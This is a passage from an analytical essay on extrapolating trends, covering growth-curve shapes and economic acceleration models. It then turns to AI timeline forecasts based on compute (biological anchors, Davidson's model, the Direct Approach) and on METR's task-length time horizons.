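The near-tie arises because Wright's law reduces to Moore's law when production grows exponentially. Wright's law makes cost proportional to x^(−b), where x is cumulative production, so if x is proportional to exp(gt), cost is proportional to exp(−bgt). The two laws can be told apart only when production's growth rate changes, which is also when the choice between them matters most. If production stalls, Wright's law predicts that costs will stop falling, and Moore's law predicts that they will keep falling.

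### What shape the curve has

So far the trend has been exponential, a straight line in powers of ten. Other curves can look the same over the period with data. A logistic curve has a ceiling K and reaches half of it at time t₀:

y = K / [1 + exp(−r(t − t₀))]

Here y is the quantity itself, not its logarithm. Long before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is far larger than 1, so the 1 hardly matters and

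y ≈ K exp(−rt₀) × exp(rt)

This is exponential growth at rate r. The ceiling and the midpoint appear only in the product K exp(−rt₀), so the early data can determine that product but not K. For a quantity that triples every year, a ceiling ten times higher with a midpoint about two years later produces the same early curve.

Suppose the quantity in the first example has a ceiling at ten times its current level. The quantity would never come near the threshold, which is more than 300,000 times the current level. Yet ten years of data would give almost no warning, because the ceiling would have lowered the latest reading by less than 0.05 powers of ten, a quarter of the noise. The forecaster has to judge from physics, cost or other outside knowledge whether there is a ceiling below the threshold. Giving such a ceiling a 20% chance would cut the random walk's probability of reaching the threshold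 from 29% to 23%.

A hyperbolic curve departs from the exponential in the other direction, because its growth rate rises with its size. A single equation covers hyperbolic, exponential and constant growth:

dy/dt = s y^(1+B)

If B = 0, growth is proportional to size, which is exponential. If B = −1, the quantity adds the same amount every year. If B is positive, the growth rate s y^B rises as y does. Dividing both sides by y^(1+B) and integrating gives

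y = (y₀^(−B) − sBt)^(−1/B)

where y₀ is the value at time zero. The expression in brackets shrinks steadily and reaches zero at t = y₀^(−B)/(sB), and at that moment y is infinite. Intuitively, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. If the current growth rate is g, that period lasts 1/(gB).

The table starts each curve at a size of 1 with growth of 3% a year.

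| Curve | Size after 10 years | Size after 50 years | Tenfold after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive (B = −1) | 1.30 | 2.5 | 300 years |
| Logistic with a ceiling of 5 | 1.33 | 3.1 | never |
| Exponential (B = 0) | 1.35 | 4.5 | 77 years |
| Hyperbolic (B = 0.55) | 1.39 | 24 | 44 years |

These curves are hard to tell apart with only a decade of noisy data. Researchers still disagree about the shape even with many decades of data. Economists usually assume that productivity grows exponentially, but Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find strong evidence across countries and periods that it grows by constant amounts. They also find that the additive model gives useful long-term productivity forecasts, while the exponential model does not.

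### Letting the trend fade

Forecasters who don't know where the ceiling is can hedge with a damped trend, which Everette Gardner and Eddie McKenzie proposed in 1985. Instead of adding the full growth μ every year, the forecast multiplies it by a factor φ, slightly below 1, for each year ahead:

forecast = y(now) + μ(φ + φ² + … + φ^τ)

Support for damping comes mainly from forecasting competitions, in which organisers hold back the end of thousands of real series and score how well different methods predict it. In the M4 competition of 2018, which used 100,000 business, economic, demographic and other series, a standard method that extends the latest trend at full strength had an average error of about 13.8%, compared with about 12.7% for the damped version. The gain is modest, but the average errors of simple methods seldom differ by much over so many series.

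The competition asked for forecasts only six years ahead for yearly data and 18 months ahead for monthly data, so its finding that trends tend to fade doesn't show how fast a particular technology will slow over 20 years. The long-range forecast is very sensitive to φ. In the example where the threshold is 5.5 powers of ten away, φ = 0.98 delays the central arrival date from year 11 to year 13, and φ = 0.95 delays it to year 17. With φ = 0.9, total growth never exceeds 4.5 powers of ten, so the central forecast never reaches the threshold. Short-term data aren't enough to distinguish reliably between these values. The technologies Farmer and Lafond studied kept improving at a fairly steady pace for up to two decades, with only a slight sign of slowing, so heavy damping would probably have made those forecasts worse.

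### Growth that comes in jumps

Two forecasts of the world economy depend on growth having sped up in the past. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) describes history as a series of periods of exponential growth, each much faster than the one before. In Hanson's preferred model, from a 2000 revision of the paper, the economy doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and will double every 6.3 years once industry fully takes over.

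Each change of mode shortened the doubling time by a factor of roughly 150 to 240. If the next change does the same, the economy will double every one to two weeks. To estimate when the change would come, Hanson assumed that industry would enlarge the economy by about as much as an earlier mode had. Using farming as the earlier mode gave 1976 and using hunting gave 1996, both of which had already passed. Using the growth of animal brains before humans, which he also counted as a mode, gave 2072. A different measure of how much a mode grows gave 2067, 2075 and 2120.

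These forecasts rest on two or three past transitions, about as few as the town's three floods. They also depend on how Hanson combined the growth modes. When he simply added exponentials, he needed a fourth one to fit the industrial revolution, and the next doubling time came out between 0.05 and 4 years. In a June 1998 message in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) had forecast a doubling time between one month and four years. A later abstract by Hanson gives a doubling time measured in days.

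Hanson ran a hindcast using only data up to 1900. The simple sum of exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it actually grew 37-fold. His preferred model predicted 22-fold growth because it placed the full arrival of industry in about 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the method estimates growth rates better than dates. But the industrial revolution was well under way by 1900. A harder test would use only data from before it began, since his forecast is about a growth mode that hasn't appeared yet.

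Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* says there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow a pattern, but that Hanson's extrapolation is a reasonable best guess if they do. The extrapolation seems to be fair support for the claim that growth might speed up again, but it gives very little support for predicting that this will happen in a particular decade.

### Growth that keeps accelerating

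A hyperbolic curve accelerates continuously instead of in jumps. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted one to 2,000 years of world population and found that it became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within a decade of their paper. For comparison, Hanson fitted a hyperbola to world output and found that it became infinite in 2004.

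David Roodman, who had earlier estimated the risk of solar storms, added randomness to the curve in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). In his model, random shocks affect the economy as it grows, so history could have turned out differently and an explosion is not guaranteed. He fitted the model to world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In the fitted model, the median date at which output becomes infinite was 2047, and the chance that it never does was about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

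Roodman doesn't believe that output will become infinite, and treats the result as a sign that growth is less stable than it looks. The 1 in 10⁶⁹ is a probability within the model only, and any reasonable doubt about the model overwhelms it. The median date also moves a good deal with the data:

| Data | Median date of infinity |
|---|---|
| Output from 10,000 BCE, one reading per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 2047 |
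| The same, with yearly readings after 1950 | 2073 |
| From 1 million BCE, one reading per decade after 1950 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BCE, yearly readings after 1950 | 2060 |
| Preferred series, stopping in 2000 | 2031 |
| Brad De Long's output series, stopping in 2000 | 2022 |
| World population instead of output | 2175 |

The two rows for the preferred series amount to a small hindcast. Adding the data from 2000 to 2019 moved the median date of the explosion 16 years later, so it was still almost as far off as before. De Long's series, which Hanson also used, would have put the explosion in 2022.

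Errors in the ancient figures have little effect on the forecast. Raising or lowering the whole series within its estimated uncertainty, which is largest for the oldest dates, moves the median only to 2043 or 2050. But the ancient figures are mostly not direct measurements of output. Roodman assumed an income of $400 a person up to 10,000 BCE and filled many later gaps by assuming that income rose with population. For most of history, the model is therefore fitted to population, and fitting it to population alone gives 2175.

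The fit is worst in the period closest to the forecast. Roodman reports that output ran increasingly ahead of the model's predictions from 1820 to 1913 and has fallen steadily further behind them since 1960. If the model were right, the prediction errors would be independent of one another. His preferred parameters imply that an economy of 2019's size should grow by about 7% a year, but his data show growth of about 3%. Keeping the same B but starting from the actual growth rate moves the projected date of infinite output to around 2080.

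An exponential model does worse over the full 12,000 years, and Roodman's tests decisively reject it. So there is good evidence that growth has accelerated over the long run, but also that it has stopped accelerating, at least for now, in the last 60 years. A forecaster has to decide which period is the better guide to the coming decades.

*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* starts from the assumption that new ideas get harder to find, so steady growth needs an ever larger population. Growth could accelerate as long as more output led to more people, and more people to more ideas. In rich countries, higher output no longer leads to larger families, so this feedback has broken, and it is unsurprising that the growth rate there has been flat since about 1880. On this account, growth would accelerate again if output once more increased the supply of whatever produces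 ideas. Roodman considers AI the most plausible way for that to happen, but the timing can't be inferred from a data series that ends in 2019.

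## AI timelines based on computing power

To estimate when advanced AI will arrive, forecasters often use a narrower trend than the growth of the world economy, which is the amount of computation developers use to train AI systems. During training, a system adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, as it processes a huge number of examples. Researchers measure this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication.

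The forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train a system that matches human abilities, and projects how much developers will be able to use in each future year. The forecast date is the year when the projected amount reaches the estimated requirement.

### The crossing date

The projection usually tracks effective compute, which is the computation used to train an AI system multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a new algorithm achieves the same performance with half the computation, effective compute doubles even though the hardware hasn't changed. Three trends therefore multiply together:

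growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in computation per dollar × algorithmic progress

If effective compute grows by a constant factor g each year, then after n years it is gⁿ times its current level. Setting gⁿ equal to required/current and taking logarithms gives

years = log(required / current) / log(g)

Suppose the largest training run so far used 10²³ FLOP and a human-level system needs 10³⁵, or 10¹² times as much. Effective compute would close that gap in about 22 years if it grew 3.6-fold a year (12/log₁₀ 3.6), or in about 12 years if it grew 10.7-fold a year (12/log₁₀ 10.7).

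| Yearly growth | Gap of 9 powers of ten | Gap of 12 | Gap of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 23 years | 30 years | 38 years |
| 3.6-fold | 16 years | 22 years | 27 years |
| 10.7-fold | 9 years | 12 years | 15 years |

The date depends on the logarithm of the requirement, so even a thousandfold error in the requirement moves the date by only about five years if growth is 3.6-fold a year. Faster growth reduces the shift, to about three years at 10.7-fold a year.

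The formula also assumes that growth stays exponential, but spending can't multiply every year for decades without outgrowing the economy. *Projecting compute trends*, from the research institute Epoch AI, projects a slowdown. In its central estimate, the compute used in the largest training run grows 3.6-fold a year between 2025 and 2030, but only about 1.9-fold a year in the 2040s. Under this projection, physical compute, which leaves out algorithmic gains, takes about 35 years to grow by twelve powers of ten, compared with 22 years if growth stayed at 3.6-fold a year.

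### The Biological Anchors report

The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), from Open Philanthropy, which estimated when training transformative AI (TAI) would become affordable. Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* defines TAI as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". Nobody had trained such a system, so Cotra estimated the computing power needed from six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors.

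The lifetime anchor is the computation that a human brain performs while growing up. The evolution anchor is the computation that all animal brains have performed since the first neurons appeared. Three more anchors assume a neural network that runs on about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times Cotra's central estimate for the human brain, and has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. For these,

training FLOP = F × H × N

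where F is the FLOP per second of operation, H is the horizon, and N is the number of attempts the network must learn from. The horizon is roughly how many seconds the network has to work before it gets useful feedback on an attempt. Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty, because anything from one second to several years seemed plausible. A year has about 30 million seconds, so going from a one-second horizon to a one-year horizon multiplies the requirement by 30 million. The genome anchor assumes far fewer parameters, about as many as there are bytes in the human genome.

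| Anchor | Weight | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Time for the requirement to halve | Largest possible reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Neural network, short horizon | 20% | 10³¹ | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, long horizon | 15% | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
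| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 100,000-fold |
| None of these is enough | 10% | – | – | – |

The weights are Cotra's judgments. She treated the long-horizon network as a cautious default and thought there was an 80% chance that it or something that needed less computation would work. She gave the most weight to the medium horizon because researchers might be able to split long tasks into shorter ones or find earlier signals of success. She thought it unlikely that even as much computation as evolution used would not be enough, because evolution is so inefficient. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned to play the video game StarCraft II with about 10²³ FLOP, which by her estimate is less than animal brains collectively perform in one second.

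Cotra also took into account that nobody had yet trained a transformative system. She ruled out requirements below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of those between that and 10²⁷, reasoning that companies would already have paid for such cheap training runs if they worked. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's.

The chance that TAI is affordable by a given year is again a weighted sum:

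P(affordable by year t) = Σ wᵢ × P(requirement under anchor i ≤ compute affordable in year t)

Cotra assumed that TAI will not arrive this century if none of the anchors is enough, so the model's probability of TAI by 2100 cannot exceed 90%. The three anchors that require the least computation together have a weight of 35%, and the medium-horizon anchor raises the total to 65%. The 50% point therefore lies near the middle of the medium-horizon distribution, at about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

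Cotra's best-guess forecast used a probability distribution only for the requirement and a single path for each trend. The price of computation halved every 2.5 years, and spending on the largest training run reached $1 billion in 2025 and then doubled every two years until it levelled off at about 1% of GDP. Cotra counted algorithmic progress as a fall in the requirement rather than a rise in effective compute, but the ratio in the crossing-date formula is the same either way.

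Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image-recognition models and found that the best one from 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, a model from 2012, to match its performance. The computation needed had therefore halved about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, but not for a transformative system that doesn't exist yet. She wrote that she had done "very little research" on this trend. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that she spent most of her time on the requirement, whose distribution spans more than 20 powers of ten.

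*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives the original results as about a 15% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050. *Biological Anchors*, a summary by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. By 2022 Cotra had moved her own median to 2040.

### Davidson's model and its recalculation

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a model in which AI speeds up its own development. It assumes that automating all cognitive tasks takes 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and automating 20% of them takes 10³². In the model, investors recognise AI's potential and spend much more once it can automate about 6% of tasks, and AI systems do a growing share of the research on hardware and algorithms. With Davidson's best-guess settings, full automation arrives around 2040. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*,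 Alexander's 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, reports that the change moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

A more elaborate model can contain assumptions that its users don't notice. Davidson's code calculates the computation needed to automate easy tasks from two settings, the requirement for all tasks and the gap between 20% and 100% automation. Suppose a user decides that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more computation, and widens the gap to keep the 20% requirement at 10³². The code then lowers the requirement for automating 5% of tasks by a factor of about 12. As a result, investors in the model notice AI's potential about two and a half years earlier, even though the user meant only to make the hardest tasks harder.

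In 2025 John Crox updated Davidson's model with Epoch's measurements of how fast compute and algorithms had actually improved. He also lowered the requirement. The dates for full automation were:

| Growth in effective compute | Requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP | Requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| About 2.5-fold a year (original) | 2040 | 2032 |
| About 12-fold a year (Epoch) | late 2034 | late 2028 |

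Crox estimated about 2030 overall, with a conservative scenario of 2035 and an aggressive one of 2026. Alexander attributes the 2030 date to Epoch's growth figures, but the table shows that they account for only about half of the shift. Without the lower requirement, the model would still give late 2034.

To get the lower requirement, Crox estimated that the best systems of late 2024 had used about 10²⁷ effective FLOP and could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. In Davidson's central estimate, going from 1% to 100% automation takes a millionfold increase in effective FLOP. Together, these estimates put full automation at about 2 × 10³² effective FLOP. This method is more direct than a comparison with brains because it starts from what existing systems can do. But the share of tasks they can automate is hard to measure, and Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable.

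The simple formula gives almost the same answer as the full model here. The gap from 10²⁷ to 2 × 10³² is 5.3 powers of ten, which takes 4.9 years to close at 12-fold growth per year, so the crossing would come near the end of 2029. Feedback from AI to its own development brings that date forward by only about a year.

### How much of the error came from algorithms

Alexander concludes that Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and hardware prices but far too low on algorithmic progress. They assumed about 30% a year, whereas Epoch estimates 200%, a threefold improvement each year. Later research showed that measured progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task. AlexNet's task was easy by 2019, so researchers had already found most of the large reductions in the computing power it required. More reductions remained for the harder tasks that the most advanced systems attempt.

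The retrospective gives the original models' growth in effective compute as 3.6-fold a year and the actual growth as 10.7-fold. Alexander gets 10.7 by multiplying Epoch's figure for physical compute alone, which is also 3.6, by 3.0 for algorithms. The original models' rate was probably closer to the 2.5-fold that Crox used for Davidson's model. Cotra's trends after 2025 multiply to between 2.3-fold and 2.6-fold a year until spending levels off. Her median also implies a rate in this range, because going from 10²³ FLOP in 2020 to the equivalent of 3 × 10³⁴ in 2050 requires average growth of about 2.4-fold a year. A 3.6-fold rate would have brought the median to about 2041. The 3.6-fold rate could still be right for a period that includes the early 2020s, when Cotra expected spending to jump.

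This affects how much of the error came from algorithms. If the original models used total growth of 3.6-fold a year, including 1.3-fold from algorithms, their growth rate for physical compute was 2.8-fold, not far below the measured 3.6-fold. Algorithms then account for about three quarters of the error, measured in powers of ten. If total growth in the models was 2.5-fold, their rate for physical compute was only 1.9-fold, and algorithms account for a little over half of the error. The assumption about algorithmic progress was the larger mistake either way, but the second calculation doesn't support the claim that the other trends were nearly right.

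The measured rate also conflicts with Cotra's limit on algorithmic progress. She capped the total gain for the medium-horizon anchor at a factor of 1,000, which threefold yearly progress would reach in just over six years. Yearly growth would then fall from about 10.7-fold to 3.6-fold, and closing a gap of twelve powers of ten would take about 16 years instead of 12. Using the faster rate for the whole period therefore assumes a much higher cap.

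### Objections to the anchors and the trends

The blogger Nostalgebraist argues that the model amounts to little more than the assumption that Moore's law will continue, meaning here that computation will keep getting cheaper. If it gets cheaper for long enough, any finite amount of computation becomes affordable, even the amount needed to re-run evolution. Alexander replies that this is only one of many background assumptions, and that human-level AI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law fails.

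The objection matters less the faster the other trends grow. Suppose computation per dollar has been rising by 40% a year and then stops improving. If total growth was 2.5-fold a year, it falls to 1.8-fold, and the wait to close a gap of twelve powers of ten rises from 30 years to 48. If total growth was 10.7-fold a year, the wait rises only from about 12 years to 14. Nostalgebraist was therefore right that the original forecast depended heavily on cheaper hardware. The newer forecasts depend more on spending and algorithms, and spending can't keep growing at its recent pace indefinitely.

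Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, objected to the anchors because he did not believe we can estimate how much computation engineers will need from the amount used by brains or evolution. He also expected a new approach to make the calculation irrelevant, just as new knowledge made it possible to build aeroplanes in 1920 that nobody could have built in 1900. He thought that if building such an AI with existing methods would take until the 2050s, people would probably find better methods first.

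Alexander replies that the extreme anchors roughly cancel, and that using only the medium-horizon network hardly changes the forecast. This doesn't answer the objection, because the weights already put the median near that anchor, so removing the others was bound to have little effect, and because that anchor is also an analogy with the brain.

Alexander replies that no new approach has overturned the old trends so far. The closest to doing so is test-time compute, which means letting a system do more computation while it works on an answer, and which became important around 2024. Cotra's model doesn't include it, but Alexander considers its effect small compared with a gap of twelve orders of magnitude. He accepts that Yudkowsky was right to expect human-level AI before 2050, though it now seems likely to come from faster progress with existing methods.

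In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky defends a more modest use of the method. He agrees that developers probably won't build transformative AI through one enormous training run, and that a lack of data or research could delay it even when computation is plentiful. But if people can afford even the largest plausible training runs by 2060, he thinks it would be somewhat surprising if nobody had built it by then. He put the chance of transformative AI at 10% or more by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two thirds by 2100.

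The argument from computing power supports an upper limit on the date better than a lower one. If growth is faster than expected, computation should be plentiful even sooner, so the conclusion that it will be plentiful by a given date still holds. But underestimating growth undermines any claim that an early arrival is unlikely. Karnofsky had little sympathy for estimates that put the probability of arrival by 2036 above 50%, but even Crox's conservative scenario gives a date of 2035.

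Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that fixed growth rates made Cotra's model overconfident. Cotra had given the requirement a very wide distribution, but used single values for the price of computation and algorithmic progress. Cotra also published conservative and aggressive forecasts and a spreadsheet in which readers could change the inputs, but the headline probability still comes from one set of growth rates.

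Suppose the gap is normally distributed around twelve powers of ten, with a standard deviation of 3.5. If growth is certain to be 2.5-fold a year, the chance of closing the gap within 15 years is about 4%. If there is a 20% chance that growth is 10.7-fold instead, the chance of closing it in that time rises to about 20%, while the median moves only from 30 years to 27. Treating the growth rate as certain therefore distorts the probability of early arrival much more than the median. Alexander notes that Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of AI arriving as early as the median forecast of 2026.

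Forecasters could have used other people's estimates to set these ranges. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's values with those of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Cotra and the superforecasters disagree about how fast computation gets cheaper, which accounts for much of the difference in the model's output.

### Using scaling laws instead of biology

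Epoch's Direct Approach, published in 2023, estimates the required computing power from the measured performance of language models, with no comparison to brains. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains the method and tests how much its results change with different inputs.

The method starts from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's performance to its size and training data. DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted

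L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, N is the number of parameters, and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that would remain with unlimited resources. As L − E shrinks, an ideal judge needs to read more of the model's writing to distinguish it from human writing.

Epoch assumes that AI will be transformative once a human judge can't identify its scientific writing within the length of a typical paper. Human judges need to read more text than an ideal judge would, so Epoch multiplies the ideal judge's amount by a "slowdown factor", with an 80% range of 6.6 to 433. The default settings give a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, 50% by 2033 and 79% by 2100.

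Small changes in these inputs have large effects. If developers divide computation C optimally between parameters and data, L − E is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With DeepMind's values of α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the exponent is about −0.154. To deceive the judge for ten times as long, the model needs L − E to be ten times smaller, which requires 10^(1/0.154), or about 10^6.5, times as much computation.

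| Change to the default settings | Approximate increase in the central requirement | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2033 |
| Slowdown factor of 5 to 100 | 2.5 powers of ten | 2039 |
| Text must deceive the judge for ten times as long | 6.5 powers of ten | 2057 |
| Slowdown factor of 2 to 5 | 8 powers of ten | 2076 |

The dates come from Convergence Analysis, and the increases follow from the scaling law. The first 2.5 powers of ten add only six years, but the last 1.5 in the table add 19, because the Direct Approach limits both algorithmic progress and the share of the world economy that can be spent on one training run. Changes in the other direction had much less effect, and no combination gave a median before 2025. By default, the model excludes requirements that existing training runs had already reached.

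The scaling law is also uncertain. In 2024 Epoch's researchers recovered DeepMind's data from a published graph and found that the original formula fitted the data poorly. With their new values of α and β, 0.35 and 0.37, deceiving the judge for ten times as long takes about 10^5.6 times as much computing power, down from 10^6.5. When Convergence Analysis put the new formula into a separate version of the model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2054 to 2044, and the chance of it arriving by 2030 rose from 10% to 19%. These dates aren't comparable with the 2033 above because that version differs in other assumptions too.

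The Direct Approach replaces doubtful analogies with a measured relationship, but it must extend that relationship far beyond the models used to fit it. It also assumes that an AI whose papers look like a scientist's can do a scientist's work. This is doubtful, because a convincing paper doesn't show that the experiments behind it were worth doing.

### The trend of 2018

An earlier trend in computing power is now old enough to test with a hindcast. In 2018, OpenAI's "AI and Compute" reported that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is about 11.5-fold growth a year (2^(12/3.4)).

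The most demanding system in the analysis was DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, which used about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Extending the trend 65 months to March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, gives about 10²⁹ FLOP. GPT-4 used roughly 3 × 10²⁵, so the forecast was too high by a factor of several thousand. Growth between the two systems averaged about 2.5-fold a year. That rate probably understates the general trend, because AlphaGo Zero was unusually large for its time. Epoch measured four- to fivefold growth a year across many systems.

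Forecasters could have seen from the cost that the 2018 trend couldn't last. If computation per dollar rises by 40% a year, spending must grow about eightfold a year for computation to grow 11.5-fold. AlphaStar's training run cost about $1 million in 2019, and at that rate a comparable leading run would have cost about $300 billion by 2025. The historical data fitted an exponential well, but they included a period when budgets were still small enough for developers to increase them quickly.

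The 11.5-fold growth estimated in 2018 was for physical compute alone, but it is close to recent estimates for effective compute. A forecaster who had extended it and ignored better algorithms would have been nearly right about effective compute, because overestimating the growth in physical compute would have roughly offset the omission.

Alexander's 2026 figures, taken from Epoch, are that physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold. At those rates, closing a gap of twelve powers of ten would take about 12 years. With Epoch's higher figure of fivefold growth in physical compute, it would take about 10. Algorithmic progress is harder to measure than physical compute, and the results depend on the task. If physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year but algorithms improved only twofold, closing the gap would take about 14 years. If they improved fivefold, it would take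 just under 10.

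## Forecasts from the length of tasks AI can complete

Forecasters who rely on trends in computing power have to guess how much computation a human-level system would need. They can avoid that guess by instead measuring what AI systems can already do and extending the trend. The best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research non-profit, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They found that the horizons of the leading systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to 110 minutes for its o3.

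### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR's researchers first hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and recorded how long they took to complete tasks. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which is an average taken on a logarithmic scale. When a task had no usable times, a researcher estimated its length.

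The original suite had 170 tasks. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about 3 seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about 8 hours. Each AI system attempted each task about eight times, and METR counted each attempt as a success or a failure.

AI systems succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. For each system, METR fits a logistic curve to this decline:

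P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

When t equals h, the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For a system with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.86, the curve gives a 77% chance of success on a 15-minute task and 23% on a 4-hour task. The system's 80% time horizon is 12 minutes. In METR's data, the 80% horizons are typically 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizons.

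A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a system can work unattended. AI systems usually finish the same tasks much faster. A system's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, as an example. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

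### From a trend line to a date

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The slope gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. As in the forecasts based on computing power, the time to reach a target is the number of doublings still needed multiplied by the doubling time.

Their target was 167 hours, a month of full-time work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours. The target is 13.9 times as long, which is 3.8 doublings away. The forecast depends heavily on which data the forecaster uses to estimate the doubling time:

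| Data behind the trend | Doubling time | Time from 12 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025, original tasks | 207 days | 2.2 years |
| From 2019, with newer tasks for systems since 2023 | 196 days | 2.0 years |
| 2023–2025, without the shortest tasks | 172 days | 1.8 years |
| 2024 systems, original tasks | 143 days | 1.5 years |
| Since 2024, newer tasks | 89 days | 0.9 years |
| SWE-bench Verified, late 2023 to 2024 | about 70 days | 0.7 years |

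The newer tasks belong to Time Horizon 1.1, a suite of 228 tasks that METR (2026) released in January. SWE-bench Verified is a separate set of software problems. The doubling time measured on it is probably too short, because the people who estimated how long the problems take seem to have underestimated the easiest ones, which makes the older systems look weaker than they were.

If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 207 days from February 2026, it will reach a working month in spring 2028, or in January 2027 if it doubles every 89 days. The 95% interval around the 207-day estimate gives a wait of 1.7 to 2.5 years, which excludes the earlier date because the interval was calculated as if one trend held for the whole period.

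The long window has the advantage of more data. Kwa and colleagues had only seven leading systems from 2024 and 2025, and said they had little confidence in a trend from those alone. Analysts also noticed the faster growth before they chose 2024 as the starting point, so a simple significance test would exaggerate the evidence for a break. The same problem arises in the search for a turning point in the history of war. The argument for the short window is that o3 was already significantly above the long-run trend line, and later systems have been further above it.

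An error in the trend's slope changes the forecast date much more than an error in its level. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. At a doubling time of 218 days, the horizon would reach one working month after eight doublings, or 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that date would be 0.6 years later, but if the doubling time were twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later.

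### Curves that agree about the past

The straight line is itself an assumption. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) cites several statistical critiques of METR's trend. In one critique, from February 2026, Jonas Moss fitted four shapes to the growth of AI ability: a straight line (exponential growth in the horizon), two curves that accelerate, and one that levels off.

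All four models fitted almost equally well. Each had a Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, of about 0.067. A second score, based on the probability each model assigned to results left out of the fit, differed between models by at most about 6 points summed over the dataset, which is small for thousands of attempts, many of which repeat the same task.

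The forecasts differed widely depending on the curve. The curve that levels off almost never reached a horizon of one working month. An equal mix of the two accelerating curves reached 125 working years in about 2031, even at 80% reliability. Some forecasters use that horizon as the threshold for automating coding.

Moss first fitted the four shapes to only METR's newer data. Including systems going back to 2019 might have ruled out some of them, but when Moss refitted all four with the older systems included, their scores differed by only about 3 points. The older data contained a kink that none of the smooth curves followed well.

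A simplified example shows how similar fits can give such different dates. Suppose the horizon has doubled every four months for two years and now stands at about 12 hours, and each measurement is typically off by a factor of 1.4, roughly what METR's error bars imply. Now suppose the trend curves slightly, so that it lies a third of a doubling to one side of the steady-doubling line at both ends of the two years and a sixth of a doubling to the other side in the middle.

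| Curve | Typical distance from the line over the two years | Reaches 167 hours after |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | – | 15 months |
| Bends upward | 11% | 9 months |
| Bends downward | 11% | never (peaks at about 38 hours) |

With a dozen systems, a bend of this size would be only about one standard error from zero. A straight line would account for about 92% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon whether the true curve was straight or slightly bent. Kwa and colleagues prefer the exponential partly because it accounts for at least 96% of the variation in their data with two adjustable numbers. That close fit is good evidence against the linear and hyperbolic curves they tried, which fitted poorly, but not against a slight bend.

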